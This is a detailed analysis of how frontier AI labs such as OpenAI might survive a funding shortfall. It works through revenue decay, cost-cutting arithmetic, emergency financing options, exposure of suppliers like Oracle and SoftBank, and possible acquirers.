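A lab could probably report a profit soon after stopping all research, if it could also get out of the computing contracts it no longer needed. How long the profit lasted would depend on how long customers kept paying for models that were no longer improving.

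### How quickly models lose their value

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). Anthropic would not necessarily lose that much revenue within six months if it stopped releasing models, because customers usually move to a lab's newest model because it is available, and many would otherwise have stayed with the old one. But they would also be looking at the newest models from other labs.

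A lab's lead can be short, as OpenAI's was in the autumn. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, tied with Anthropic's best model on a general intelligence index and cost 40% as much per task. Nineteen days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which matched its own earlier flagship on most tasks at 40% of the price. In October Google launched a Gemini 4 model at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price.

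OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on November 17 to poor reviews. Matt Shumer, an AI entrepreneur, found it almost unusable for really complex work. The developer Theo Browne "genuinely hated" parts of it, Forlini reports, but praised its ability to operate a computer. Altman conceded on launch day that OpenAI had a lot to do to make its models easier to work with. In October the company reportedly expected its run rate to reach at least $70 billion by the end of the year. At the end of November it was still about $50 billion, and insiders partly blamed the new model.

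Data from OpenRouter, a service through which developers can use many labs' models, fit this account. GPT-6.2 Astra took 5.9% of estimated spending there in the week to December 3, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 Astra at the same point after its release, according to figures that 虎嗅网 took from the tracking site 06.ai. OpenRouter handles a small part of the market, and its users can switch models more easily than most, so the data probably exaggerate the change. They also leave out ChatGPT subscriptions.

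Anthropic had a milder version of the same trouble in the summer. Its revenue still grew 47% in the third quarter, but that was down from 144% in the second. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a run of models that users disliked while OpenAI's were impressive.

Neither lab's revenue fell during the weak period for its models, though growth slowed or stopped. That is encouraging for a lab that wants to live off its existing models, but OpenAI's sales have been flat for only two months, and both labs were still training. OpenAI said on November 30 that it had paused training and evaluation of its strongest model in September to do safety research, and that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A lab that released nothing for a year would almost certainly do worse than either.

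### The spiral

Suppose a lab has annual revenue of $40 billion when its funding stops. It spends 40% of that revenue on serving customers, $14 billion on marketing, administration and other staff, and $30 billion on research, so it loses $20 billion a year. Each year the board cuts spending by the amount of the previous year's loss, starting with research, and the lab loses a quarter of its revenue because its models are weaker.

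| Billions of dollars | Before the cuts | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 40 | 30 | 22.5 | 16.9 |
| Serving customers | 16 | 12 | 9 | 6.8 |
| Other costs | 14 | 14 | 14 | 13.5 |
| Research | 30 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Loss | 20 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.4 |

The board aims to break even every year and misses every time, because each cut also loses customers:

net saving = spending cut − (gross margin × revenue lost)

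In the first year, the board cuts $20 billion of spending, and the lab loses $10 billion of revenue as a result. At a gross margin of 60%, the lost revenue reduces gross profit by $6 billion, so the net saving is $14 billion. Over three years, the lab loses about $14 billion instead of $60 billion, but by then it has shrunk by more than half and has no research left.

Compute contracts make this much worse. If half of the first $20 billion cut were rent the lab still owed, it would lose $16 billion in the first year instead of $6 billion, so cutting two thirds of its research would reduce its loss by only a fifth.

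If the lab instead stopped all research at once, it would make a profit of $10 billion a year while it kept its customers. If it lost a quarter of its revenue, its annual profit would fall to $4 billion, and if it then lost a quarter of the remaining revenue, it would lose $500 million a year. It would therefore have a year or two of profit, which could help it repay debts or find a buyer.

The 25% annual loss of revenue is a guess, because no lab with revenue on this scale has stopped training large models, though some Chinese start-ups have. If the lab lost only 10% of its revenue a year, it would still have more than $5 billion a year for research in the third year, and might last until funding returned.

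### Customers who leave early

In the example, customers leave because the models get worse. They might leave sooner if they doubted the lab would survive. A business that builds a product on a model has to retest it when switching models, and would rather do that on its own schedule than in the week its supplier fails.

Customers can leave fairly easily. Sacra notes that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models come out, so many already have a second supplier. Losing even a few large customers could also do a lot of damage. Anthropic's five largest supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of $1.7 billion each.

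No customer is known to have left a frontier lab over the lab's finances, but some have switched for reasons other than quality. The legal software company Spellbook moved much of its model spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. Customers that worry about competing with a supplier may well also worry about it going bankrupt.

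Metered sales would fall first. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI's run rate combines income from active subscriptions with a projection of future use based on recent data. Customers who moved half their work elsewhere would lower that projection long before any of them cancelled a contract. Nervous customers would also be less willing to sign the multi-year deals that a struggling lab most needs.

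### Getting more from the users who stay

OpenAI introduced advertising to ChatGPT in February 2026. Altman had once called the idea "unsettling" and a "last resort" (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Advertising revenue reached an annualised $1 billion in August and $3 billion by early December. OpenAI based the December figure on its sales on Cyber Monday, one of the biggest online shopping days of the year, so a normal day would give a lower one. Even $3 billion is only about $2.70 a year per free user, and OpenAI would have needed about $41 per free user to cover its 2026 cash burn from advertising alone.

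Raising subscription prices could increase revenue. If OpenAI charged each of its 100 million paying users another $5 a month and nobody left, it would earn an extra $6 billion a year. But someone paying $20 a month would pay 25% more, and if a fifth of such subscribers cancelled, OpenAI would lose everything it gained from the increase on that plan. They could switch to Anthropic, whose basic plan also costs $20.

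OpenAI cut prices on its latest models to win business customers, according to 金融界, and Anthropic estimated that its price cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. A lab that raised its prices in this market would probably lose a lot of business to its rivals, especially if its models were already falling behind.

Tighter limits on free use would save computing power and push some people to subscribe. If 1% of free users took a $20-a-month plan, OpenAI would gain about $2.6 billion a year. Together with the subscription increase and a doubling of advertising revenue, that comes to less than $12 billion, about a quarter of what OpenAI expects to burn in 2026.

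## Would lenders and suppliers keep it alive?

Suppliers would probably keep a failing lab going for a while, because some would lose more from its collapse than from waiting for their money. Banks and bond investors would be harder to persuade, since a lab owns little that they could sell if it stopped paying. Neither group is likely to cover the roughly $100 billion that OpenAI's forecasts leave unfunded by 2030.

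### Why a lab is a poor borrower

Shareholders may accept a high risk of failure for a chance to make many times their investment. A lender earns only the agreed interest, however well the borrower does, so it wants a borrower with steady profits or with assets it could seize and sell. OpenAI has no profits and rents most of its computing equipment. It also has no credit rating from a major agency, and many insurers and pension funds limit how much unrated debt they hold.

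OpenAI could still pledge some assets, such as unpaid invoices, which lenders often advance money against. If half of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue came from businesses that pay two months late, those customers would owe it about $3.3 billion at any time. A lender that advanced 80% of this would provide $2.7 billion, enough to cover about three weeks of cash burn at the 2026 rate.

OpenAI's intellectual property is probably worth far more. It includes the company's brand, code and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. But models lose value within months, and a lender would be selling them just after the lab had failed, perhaps without the staff who know how to run them. Before the camera maker Kodak went bankrupt in 2012, an adviser valued its digital-imaging patents at more than $2 billion, but Kodak sold them for about $525 million. No frontier lab is known to have borrowed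 against its intellectual property alone.

Banks have nevertheless offered labs cheap credit. OpenAI's $4 billion credit line from 2024 was unsecured, with interest one percentage point above a standard benchmark, according to CNBC's *OpenAI gets $4 billion revolving credit line on top of latest funding*. The rate was about 6% at the time. Anthropic obtained a $2.5 billion line in 2025, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Seeks Billions of Dollars in New Credit Amid IPO Preparations* reports. Before its IPO, it was about to expand the line to $15 billion, according to AInauten's *Anthropic Finalizing $15 Billion Pre-IPO Credit Facility*, which summarises a Bloomberg report.

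These credit lines are weak evidence of what a lab in trouble could borrow. Both companies arranged them when they could easily sell shares, and banks often lend cheaply to companies whose IPOs they hope to manage. A lab that expected trouble would want to draw the money early, before it broke a condition of the loan.

### What emergency money costs

A lab that can't sell shares on good terms has five main sources of emergency money, listed here roughly from mildest to harshest for its existing owners.

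#### A down round

New investors in a struggling company rarely accept ordinary shares. They usually ask for a liquidation preference, the right to get their money back, sometimes twice over, before other shareholders receive anything. They may also want board seats or a veto over major decisions. Suppose an investor pays $20 billion for shares with a double preference, and a rival later buys the lab for $50 billion. The investor can take the first $40 billion, leaving $10 billion for the other shareholders, including staff.

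OpenAI sold $11 billion of shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November 2026, so a sale at any lower valuation would now be a down round. Most of its investors paid much less. In August, OpenAI bought back employees' shares at a valuation of $852 billion, according to *What Happens If OpenAI Dies?* (Tiarsmith, 2026). A sale at $1 trillion would embarrass the company and hurt the November investors, but most earlier investors would still profit.

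The most likely buyers in a down round are existing investors with money to protect. OpenAI already seems to be relying on them. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) cites a financial adviser who told the *Financial Times* that none of their wealthy clients had shown interest in the autumn round and that existing investors had needed "lots of arm twisting". OpenAI's position was less desperate than this suggests, since sources quoted in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) described the round as an "opportunistic" bridge to an IPO.

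#### Convertible notes

A lab that sold convertible notes in a crisis would probably have to let investors convert them into shares at a low valuation. If investors lent $10 billion and converted it at a valuation of $40 billion, they would own a fifth of the company. Existing shareholders would lose that fifth if the lab recovered, and would rank behind the noteholders if it failed.

Anthropic has sold convertible notes from a strong position, but even its agreements contain conditions. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). A lab whose revenue was falling could lose access to this kind of money when it most needed it.

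#### Secured loans

A secured lender can seize specified assets if the borrower defaults. It usually gains influence before then, because a borrower that breaks a loan condition has to ask for a waiver, and the lender can demand higher fees or spending cuts in return. Other creditors lose out because the best assets no longer back their claims.

xAI borrowed this way in mid-2025, while it was losing money. It sold $3 billion of notes at 12.5% interest, according to Davis Polk's *xAI $3 billion senior secured notes offering*, so the notes alone cost it $375 million a year. It also took out a $2 billion loan with a first claim on its collateral, according to Davis Polk's *xAI $2 billion term loan facility*. It is unclear whether the collateral for either included the Grok models. The floating-rate part of the debt cost seven percentage points more than the benchmark, and demand was modest even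 by the standards of risky debt, as The Next Web's *SpaceX used a $20 billion bridge loan to slash Musk’s debt costs* reports.

The lenders never had to find out what the collateral was worth, because SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) noted that xAI had little revenue and that much of it came from Musk's other businesses. A month later, bankers told lenders that xAI and its sister company X would repay all their debt, roughly $17.5 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X, xAI to Repay $17.5 Billion Debt as SpaceX IPO Nears* (2026). SpaceX provided the money through a $20 billion bridge loan, whereas OpenAI has no sister company that could do the same.

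#### Credit from suppliers

A supplier can let a lab pay late, accept promissory notes or shares instead of cash, or guarantee the lab's debts to others. The supplier gains a lot of control over the lab, because it can switch off the machines the lab uses to earn revenue. Existing shareholders lose if the supplier takes shares, and other creditors lose if it takes collateral.

Anthropic has already arranged credit like this. Under an agreement that took effect in March 2026, the chip designer Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent for chips. Rijo reports that the notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period" under the contract. Anthropic saves cash now by adding the interest to the debt every quarter, but $1 billion left unpaid for five years would grow to $1.56 billion at 9% or $1.90 billion at 13%.

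Broadcom also supports a larger deal that keeps the borrowing off Anthropic's books. Investors led by funds of the investment firm Apollo committed $34.5 billion of debt to a separate company, which buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the debt. Broadcom backs $30 billion of the debt, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*. If Anthropic defaults, or the chips sell for less than expected, Broadcom covers the shortfall, according to Forkast's *Anthropic SPVs stack $71 billion in chip lease debt in 60 days*.

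Epoch AI reasonably considers the other $4.5 billion important because those investors took more direct exposure to Anthropic. But that portion was only 13% of the debt and was backed by the chips, and Anthropic was growing fast. A struggling lab would probably need a guarantee for all of the debt.

A few companies also have several roles in these deals, so a default could hit the same company several times. According to *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, in the newsletter capefearadvisors, Google sells the chips and owns part of Anthropic, while Apollo set up the leasing company, bears its first losses and buys its safer debt.

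#### Loans inside Chapter 11

A company in Chapter 11 bankruptcy can, with court approval, take a new loan that ranks ahead of most existing debts, called debtor-in-possession financing. The lender typically sets a budget and deadlines, often including one for selling the company, so it can have more practical control than the board. Existing shareholders usually lose everything, and unsecured creditors rank behind the new lender.

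Such loans are small compared with a frontier lab's spending. In 2009, the chemical company LyondellBasell arranged one of the largest ever from private lenders, at about $8 billion. OpenAI would use up that amount in nine weeks at its 2026 rate. A lab in Chapter 11 could stop paying for contracts it rejected, which would make the money last longer, but the lab would still need a quick sale or very deep cuts.

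### Debt overhang

New investors may refuse to fund a company's good project because the gains would go to its old creditors. The economist Stewart Myers set out this problem, now called debt overhang, in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (1977).

Suppose a lab owes its creditors $50 billion, but its business would sell for only $30 billion. For $10 billion it could finish a new model that would raise the sale value to $45 billion. The model would add $5 billion more than it costs to finish, so someone should fund it. The table shows who would get what, ignoring interest.

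| Source of the $10 billion | New investors receive | Old creditors receive |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, so the lab doesn't finish the model | Nothing | $30 billion |
| New shareholders | Nothing | $45 billion |
| New lenders who rank equally with the old creditors | $7.5 billion | $37.5 billion |
| New lenders who get repaid first | $10 billion | $35 billion |
| New shareholders, after old creditors cut their claims to $32 billion | $13 billion | $32 billion |

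New shareholders would lose their whole investment, and lenders ranking equally with the old creditors would lose a quarter of theirs. The lab can raise the money only if the new lenders get repaid first or the old creditors forgive some debt. Either arrangement would leave the old creditors better off than if the lab did nothing.

In Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a court can allow new lenders to be repaid before existing creditors. Outside bankruptcy, the existing creditors have to agree to this or to forgive debt, and each would prefer the others to make the sacrifice. A lab has an advantage here because it owes most of its money to a few large suppliers, who can negotiate together more easily than thousands of bondholders could.

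OpenAI had no loans in March 2026, so its overhang would come mainly from its compute contracts. OpenAI gets computing power in return for its payments, so the burden is only the part of the rent above the market price, not the contracts' full value. According to *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts* (Scott, 2026), Oracle's contract with OpenAI covers about $300 billion over five years, an average of $60 billion a year. If similar capacity became available for 20% less, OpenAI would be overpaying by $12 billion a year, and new investors would in effect be sending that money to Oracle.

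### Stability AI

Suppliers can clear debts and commitments that might deter new investors, as they reportedly did for Stability AI, the British start-up that makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. By early 2024 it was losing far more than it earned and reportedly owed cloud providers and other suppliers about $100 million. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned as chief executive in March. In June a group that included Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, invested about $80 million. The Information reported that suppliers had agreed to forgive about $100 million of debt and release the company from about $300 million of future commitments.

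The new investors took control. Parker became executive chairman, and Prem Akkaraju, who had run the visual-effects company Weta Digital, became chief executive. Stability AI survived, but it no longer competes with the frontier labs on general-purpose models. It turned towards tools for film, music, games and advertising, and in 2025 it took an investment from the advertising group WPP and announced partnerships with Electronic Arts, Universal Music and Warner Music.

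The terms fit Myers's theory well, since new money arrived along with debt forgiveness. Stability AI's suppliers reportedly gave up about $400 million between them. A large cloud company can write off its share of that without its own lenders noticing, but Oracle's contract with OpenAI alone is worth 750 times the full amount.

### Who would lose if OpenAI failed?

OpenAI's partners had taken on about $100 billion of debt by November 2025 because OpenAI relied on their credit, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions* (2025).

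**Oracle** has the most obvious problem, because its contract with OpenAI calls for average yearly payments well above OpenAI's entire expected revenue for 2026. *Oracle Says Its OpenAI Infrastructure Deal Is Fully Funded* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Oracle raised $20 billion in November, about half from selling shares and half from borrowing, while the S&P 500 was falling into a correction. According to *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026), Oracle then announced that it had all the money it needed to fulfil the contract and that any media reports to the contrary were wrong.

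The announcement addressed Oracle's ability to build the data centres but not OpenAI's ability to pay for them. Some of the funding is credit from Oracle's own suppliers, known as vendor financing, so OpenAI depends on Oracle's credit and Oracle depends on its suppliers' credit. Oracle expects positive free cash flow only from the second half of its 2028 fiscal year, which begins in December 2027. If OpenAI's sales stayed weak and it asked for relief in 2027, Oracle would still be spending more than it took in.

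**SoftBank** has invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI for about 13% of the company, Singh writes in *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* Its stake would be worth less than it paid if OpenAI's valuation fell below about $500 billion, 60% less than in November. SoftBank is also financing data centres in Texas and Ohio that OpenAI will rent on long leases, so if OpenAI failed, SoftBank would lose a tenant as well as its investment.

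SoftBank's borrowing could cause trouble much sooner. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders* that talks over a $10 billion loan against its OpenAI stake stalled until SoftBank offered a corporate guarantee. Ramesh (2026) explains in *SoftBank renews talks for $10 billion loan using OpenAI stake* that the guarantee was meant to ease lenders' doubts about private companies' valuations. SoftBank has since borrowed $10 billion through a loan tied to the shares. Singh reports that the collateral is a cash account and that SoftBank did not formally pledge the shares, but a large fall in their value could force it to add cash or repay the loan. A down round at OpenAI could therefore reduce the cash available to one of its most committed backers.

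In September SoftBank also secured an $11.87 billion two-year loan from about 20 banks, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026). It is unclear whether this loan overlaps with the $10 billion one. The banks offered more than SoftBank had asked for, but they were lending to SoftBank, which has many other assets.

**Microsoft** could absorb a loss more easily. The $17.2 billion OpenAI paid it in 2025 was only about 6% of the $282 billion Microsoft took in during its 2025 fiscal year. OpenAI does provide around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue, according to an analysis of Microsoft's filings described in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026), though Microsoft has not published that figure. Microsoft also owns a large stake in OpenAI, which gives it another reason to help.

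**CoreWeave** is much smaller and has borrowed heavily to buy its chips. By September 2025 it had announced contracts with OpenAI worth up to $22.4 billion, more than four times its revenue for that year.

These figures measure different things, and adding them together would be misleading.

| Company | Contracted or already invested | Estimates | Recent share-price moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion over five years | No reliable estimate of its loss in a default | Up as much as 3.3% after its funding statement |
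| SoftBank | $64.6 billion invested | Valued its stake at $99.6 billion in September, before its last $10 billion payment | Down as much as 13% in one day in September |
| Microsoft | $250 billion of cloud services, agreed in October 2025 | Around 70% of AI revenue | No clear move tied to OpenAI |
| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion by September 2025 | No reliable estimate of its loss in a default | Down 12% on December 4 |

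The contract values are far larger than the suppliers' likely losses. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would lose the remaining rent, but it could rent the finished data centres to someone else and cancel some of the unbuilt ones. The share prices are also noisy, because SoftBank's fell during a wider sell-off of AI shares (Stanciuc, 2026, *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*) and CoreWeave's fell during a bad week for Nvidia.

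### Would the suppliers wait?

A supplier may be patient because it would rather collect part of its rent than own an empty data centre, but it may also have no money to spare. Which of these matters more depends on why the lab has lost its funding.

Suppose a lab owes a supplier $10 billion a year and offers to pay half for the next two years. If the supplier agrees, it collects $10 billion over that period. If it refuses, the lab fails and the supplier has to find another customer.

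| Situation | If the supplier refuses | Collected over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Investors refuse only this lab | Six months empty, then a new tenant at 90% of the old rent | $13.5 billion |
| Investors abandon the whole AI sector | A year empty, then a new tenant at 40% of the old rent | $4 billion |

If only one lab is in trouble, the supplier might do better to let it fail and rent the computing capacity to a healthy rival. Anthropic's heavy spending on short-term capacity in the third quarter suggests there would be demand. If the whole sector is in trouble, the supplier does much better by accepting half the rent. But if it owes its own lenders $7 billion a year, $5 billion of rent won't cover its payments, and it can wait for the rest only if those lenders also wait.

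The suppliers with the strongest reason to help would therefore often be the least able to. CoreWeave might badly need OpenAI's business but have little cash to lend. Microsoft could afford to wait for payment, but it could also find other uses for the capacity. The figures in the example are invented, and a supplier would also consider whether the lab could ever pay in full again.

According to Tiarsmith, Zitron argues that OpenAI needs $100 billion to $200 billion a year to survive and that backers such as Microsoft and Amazon are already stretched. That is well above what OpenAI is likely to burn in 2027, even if its sales stay flat. His point about the backers is stronger, particularly for Oracle and SoftBank, which are already borrowing to meet their commitments. Still, both found lenders in the autumn of 2026 while AI shares were falling, so the bad market had made borrowing more expensive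 but not impossible.

Even generous suppliers could keep OpenAI going for only a few extra months. Its costs are about $7 billion a month. If the suppliers behind half of those costs let it defer six months of bills, it would keep $21 billion, enough to cover between three and four months of burn in the weak-sales case. OpenAI would still owe the money afterwards.

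## Would a larger technology company buy it?

Several larger companies would probably want OpenAI's staff, products and customers if it ran short of money, but few could take on the whole company. A buyer would inherit its losses and compute commitments, and would need the consent of the nonprofit that controls it. A deal for part of the company looks more likely.

### Three kinds of sale

In a full takeover, the buyer acquires the company's shares, along with its assets and liabilities. In a licence-and-hire deal, the buyer licenses the company's technology and hires most of its team, and the company continues without them. In a sale of parts, the buyer acquires only particular assets, such as a product, a chip design or a data-centre lease.

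| | Full takeover | Licence-and-hire | Sale of parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is left with the debts | The buyer | The seller | The seller, unless the buyer agrees to take some |
| Shareholder vote | Almost always | Usually not | Only for substantially all of the company |
| US merger filing | Yes, above a size threshold | Usually not | Yes, above a size threshold |

The licence in these deals is usually non-exclusive, so the seller can license the same technology to others. US merger rules treat exclusive licences as asset purchases but generally don't cover non-exclusive ones. They also don't count hiring people as an acquisition.

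### What happened in earlier deals

Most of the prices below come from press reports, because the companies published few terms.

| Seller and buyer | Price and form | Who moved | What stayed behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection and Microsoft, March 2024 | About $650 million, mostly for a licence | Co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of about 70 staff | A smaller company selling AI to businesses |
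| Adept and Amazon, June 2024 | About $330 million for a licence | Chief executive David Luan and about two thirds of the staff | A small team building AI agents for businesses |
| Character.AI and Google, August 2024 | About $2.7 billion for a licence, used largely to buy out investors | Founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and about 30 of 130 staff | The chatbot service, which turned to other developers' models |
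| Scale AI and Meta, June 2025 | $14.3 billion for 49% of the company | Chief executive Alexandr Wang and a few colleagues | The data-labelling business, which cut 14% of its staff a month later |
| Windsurf and Google, July 2025 | About $2.4 billion for a licence | Chief executive Varun Mohan and some researchers | The coding product and most staff, which the start-up Cognition bought days later |
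| Groq and Nvidia, December 2025 | About $20 billion for a licence | Founder Jonathan Ross and many of the staff | A cloud service running on Groq's chips |
| xAI and SpaceX, February 2026 | SpaceX shares, valuing xAI at $250 billion | The whole company | Nothing |

None of these sellers had run out of cash, though the three from 2024 had reason to worry about it. Adept said it would have had to devote a lot of attention to fundraising if it had kept building its own large models. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion nine months before its deal, but its chatbot, Pi, earned very little. Character.AI had millions of users but not much revenue to pay for training. The later sellers were in a stronger position. Windsurf had recently received a $3 billion offer from OpenAI, and Groq had raised $750 million three months before Nvidia's deal.

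Investors in the 2024 start-ups reportedly got back about what they had put in, or more. Investors in a lab that waited until its cash was nearly gone would probably do worse, because its staff would already be leaving and a buyer could hire them without paying for a licence.

These earlier deals were also small compared with OpenAI. Groq's, the largest with an outside buyer, was worth less than 2% of OpenAI's November valuation. The start-ups owed little, so few creditors had reason to object. If OpenAI licensed its models cheaply and let its researchers leave for the buyer while it owed suppliers many billions of dollars, those suppliers could ask a bankruptcy court to intervene. US law lets a court reverse a transfer made in the two years before a bankruptcy if the company was insolvent and received less than reasonably equivalent value. The court couldn't order the researchers back, but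 it could make the buyer pay more for the licence.

SpaceX's purchase of xAI is the only full takeover of a frontier lab in the current boom, and it's a poor guide to what an outside buyer would do. Elon Musk controlled both companies. SpaceX paid with its own shares, which were not yet publicly traded, so stock market investors couldn't push their price down in response. xAI could still raise money, having taken in $20 billion a month before the deal, though it was reportedly burning more than $1 billion a month.

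OpenAI came close to an unplanned licence-and-hire deal in November 2023, when its board fired Altman and almost all of its employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. The board reinstated him within days. *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* (Albergotti, 2025) argues from this episode that technology companies are essentially groups of talented people, and that it is useful when a failure disperses them. That described Inflection well, but it is less true of OpenAI now, because a company that hired all its researchers would still not have ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

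### Who could afford it?

Mallaby predicted that OpenAI would run out of money by mid-2027 and be "absorbed by Microsoft, Amazon or another cash-rich behemoth" (quoted in Tangermann, *Financial Expert Says OpenAI Is on the Verge of Running Out*). "Cash-rich" no longer describes Amazon well. Three of the four likeliest buyers had negative free cash flow in the latest figures, meaning they spent more on buildings and equipment than their businesses brought in.

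| Company | Capital spending planned for 2026 | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | About $200 billion | −$9.1 billion in the third quarter; $19.7 billion over twelve months |
| Amazon | About $220 billion | −$42.4 billion over twelve months |
| Meta | $135 billion to $145 billion | −$2.1 billion in the third quarter |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion, according to Fortune | About $72 billion in the year to June 2025 |

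The Microsoft cash figure is old, and its spending has grown a lot since.

The most detailed figures are for Alphabet. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's operations brought in $42.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but it spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment. To meet its plan for the year, it has to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter. If its operations bring in no more than in the third quarter, it will be $21 billion to $31 billion short for the quarter. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that it plans capital spending of $300 billion for 2027. At the pace of the first nine months of 2026, its operations would bring in about $170 billion that year, leaving a gap of $130 billion before any acquisition.

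Meta's third-quarter operating income fell 37% to $13.0 billion, even though revenue grew 26% (Meta, 2026). *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the company's cash flow and spending forecast. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, is sticking to the $220 billion plan despite investors' worries, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026).

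These companies could choose to spend less, however. Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion over twelve months, which implies net capital spending of about $211 billion. If it had spent half as much, it would have had $63 billion left over. A company might be willing to build more slowly if buying the lab brought it customers and data-centre capacity that it would otherwise have to win and build. A big technology company can also still raise a lot of money, as Alphabet did when it sold $84.8 billion of shares in June, including $10 billion to Berkshire Hathaway, and $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter.

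Nobody could pay $1.25 trillion in cash, but a failing OpenAI would cost far less. If the price fell by 90%, to $125 billion, it would be only slightly more than Alphabet raised from its June share sale and third-quarter notes combined. The buyer would then have to fund the losses. In the weak-sales case, OpenAI burns $73 billion a year, so two years of burn would exceed the purchase price unless the buyer made cuts.

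Microsoft could save more than most buyers by buying OpenAI. About half of OpenAI's spending in 2025 went to Microsoft, which would provide that capacity at cost if it owned the lab. The saving would be smaller than OpenAI's bill, because Microsoft would lose the revenue.

Apple is the obvious buyer among companies that aren't racing to build data centres. It had almost $100 billion of free cash flow in its 2025 fiscal year and has no leading model of its own. But its largest acquisition was the headphone maker Beats, for $3 billion, so buying a frontier lab would be very unusual for it. Anthropic probably has more than $200 billion after its listing and could buy parts of a rival, though it also has about $70 billion of compute bills due within a year.

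Many of the possible buyers already own part of a lab. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) describes these stakes as hedges on the companies' own AI work, kept too small to give control because control would raise red flags. The stakes give the companies a reason to rescue a failing lab. But Microsoft already has a licence to OpenAI's models, and Amazon already sells them to its cloud customers, so each would gain less from a takeover than a buyer without that access.

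### Why the buyers may run short together

*Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity* (Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, 1992) explains why a distressed company may get a poor price even for good assets. A specialised asset is worth most to other companies in the same industry, because they know how to use it. If the whole industry is in trouble, those companies are short of money too. The asset then goes to an outsider, who bids low because it has to hire experts to run the asset and worries about overpaying.

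The price in an auction ends up close to the most that the second-highest bidder can pay. Suppose a lab is worth $200 billion to one technology company, $180 billion to another and $70 billion to an investment fund, but in a crisis the bidders can raise only part of those amounts. The lab would then sell for less than the roughly $180 billion it would otherwise fetch.

| Closure | First company can pay | Second company can pay | Fund can pay | Result |
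|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-lab | $200 billion | $180 billion | $70 billion | First company buys for about $180 billion |
| Sector-wide | $50 billion | $40 billion | $70 billion | Fund buys for about $50 billion |
| General credit crisis | $50 billion | $40 billion | $10 billion | First company buys for about $40 billion |

The figures are invented, but sales of used aircraft give the pattern some support. In *Do Asset Fire Sales Exist?* (1998), Todd Pulvino found that airlines with weak finances sold planes at a discount of about 14%, and that the discount appeared when the industry was depressed but not when it was booming. A lab would probably sell at a larger discount, because its models are out of date within a year and its researchers can resign, while an airline can store a plane until prices recover.

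The theory fits a single-lab closure least well, because healthy rivals would compete for the lab's assets. Even in a sector-wide closure, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft would still have large businesses outside AI, whereas struggling airlines had no comparable businesses outside aviation. They would probably also cut their building plans, freeing cash. But their shares would be worth less as payment, and their boards would have to justify buying more AI assets just after investors had abandoned them.

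A mild example came in autumn 2026, when AI shares fell as investors worried about the sector's spending and tighter regulation after the Democrats' midterm victories, according to *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026). One investor told the *Financial Times* that the "air has come out of the bubble". Alphabet lost more than $280 billion of market value after its October results, just as OpenAI was lowering its fundraising target.

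### Who would have to agree to a sale of OpenAI?

**The OpenAI Foundation**, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appoints all the company's directors under the October 2025 restructuring and can remove them at any time. A Delaware merger normally needs the board's approval before shareholders vote, so in practice no friendly takeover could start without the Foundation's support. In February 2025, before the restructuring, the board unanimously refused a $97.4 billion offer from a group led by Musk for the nonprofit's controlling assets, but OpenAI had plenty of willing investors at the time.

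Microsoft received a 27% stake in OpenAI's restructuring, according to Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive*. The Foundation received about 26%. If later funding rounds diluted both equally, Microsoft now owns about 23% and the Foundation about 22%, before any extra shares the Foundation may receive under a warrant. If votes follow ownership, the two together could come close to a majority.

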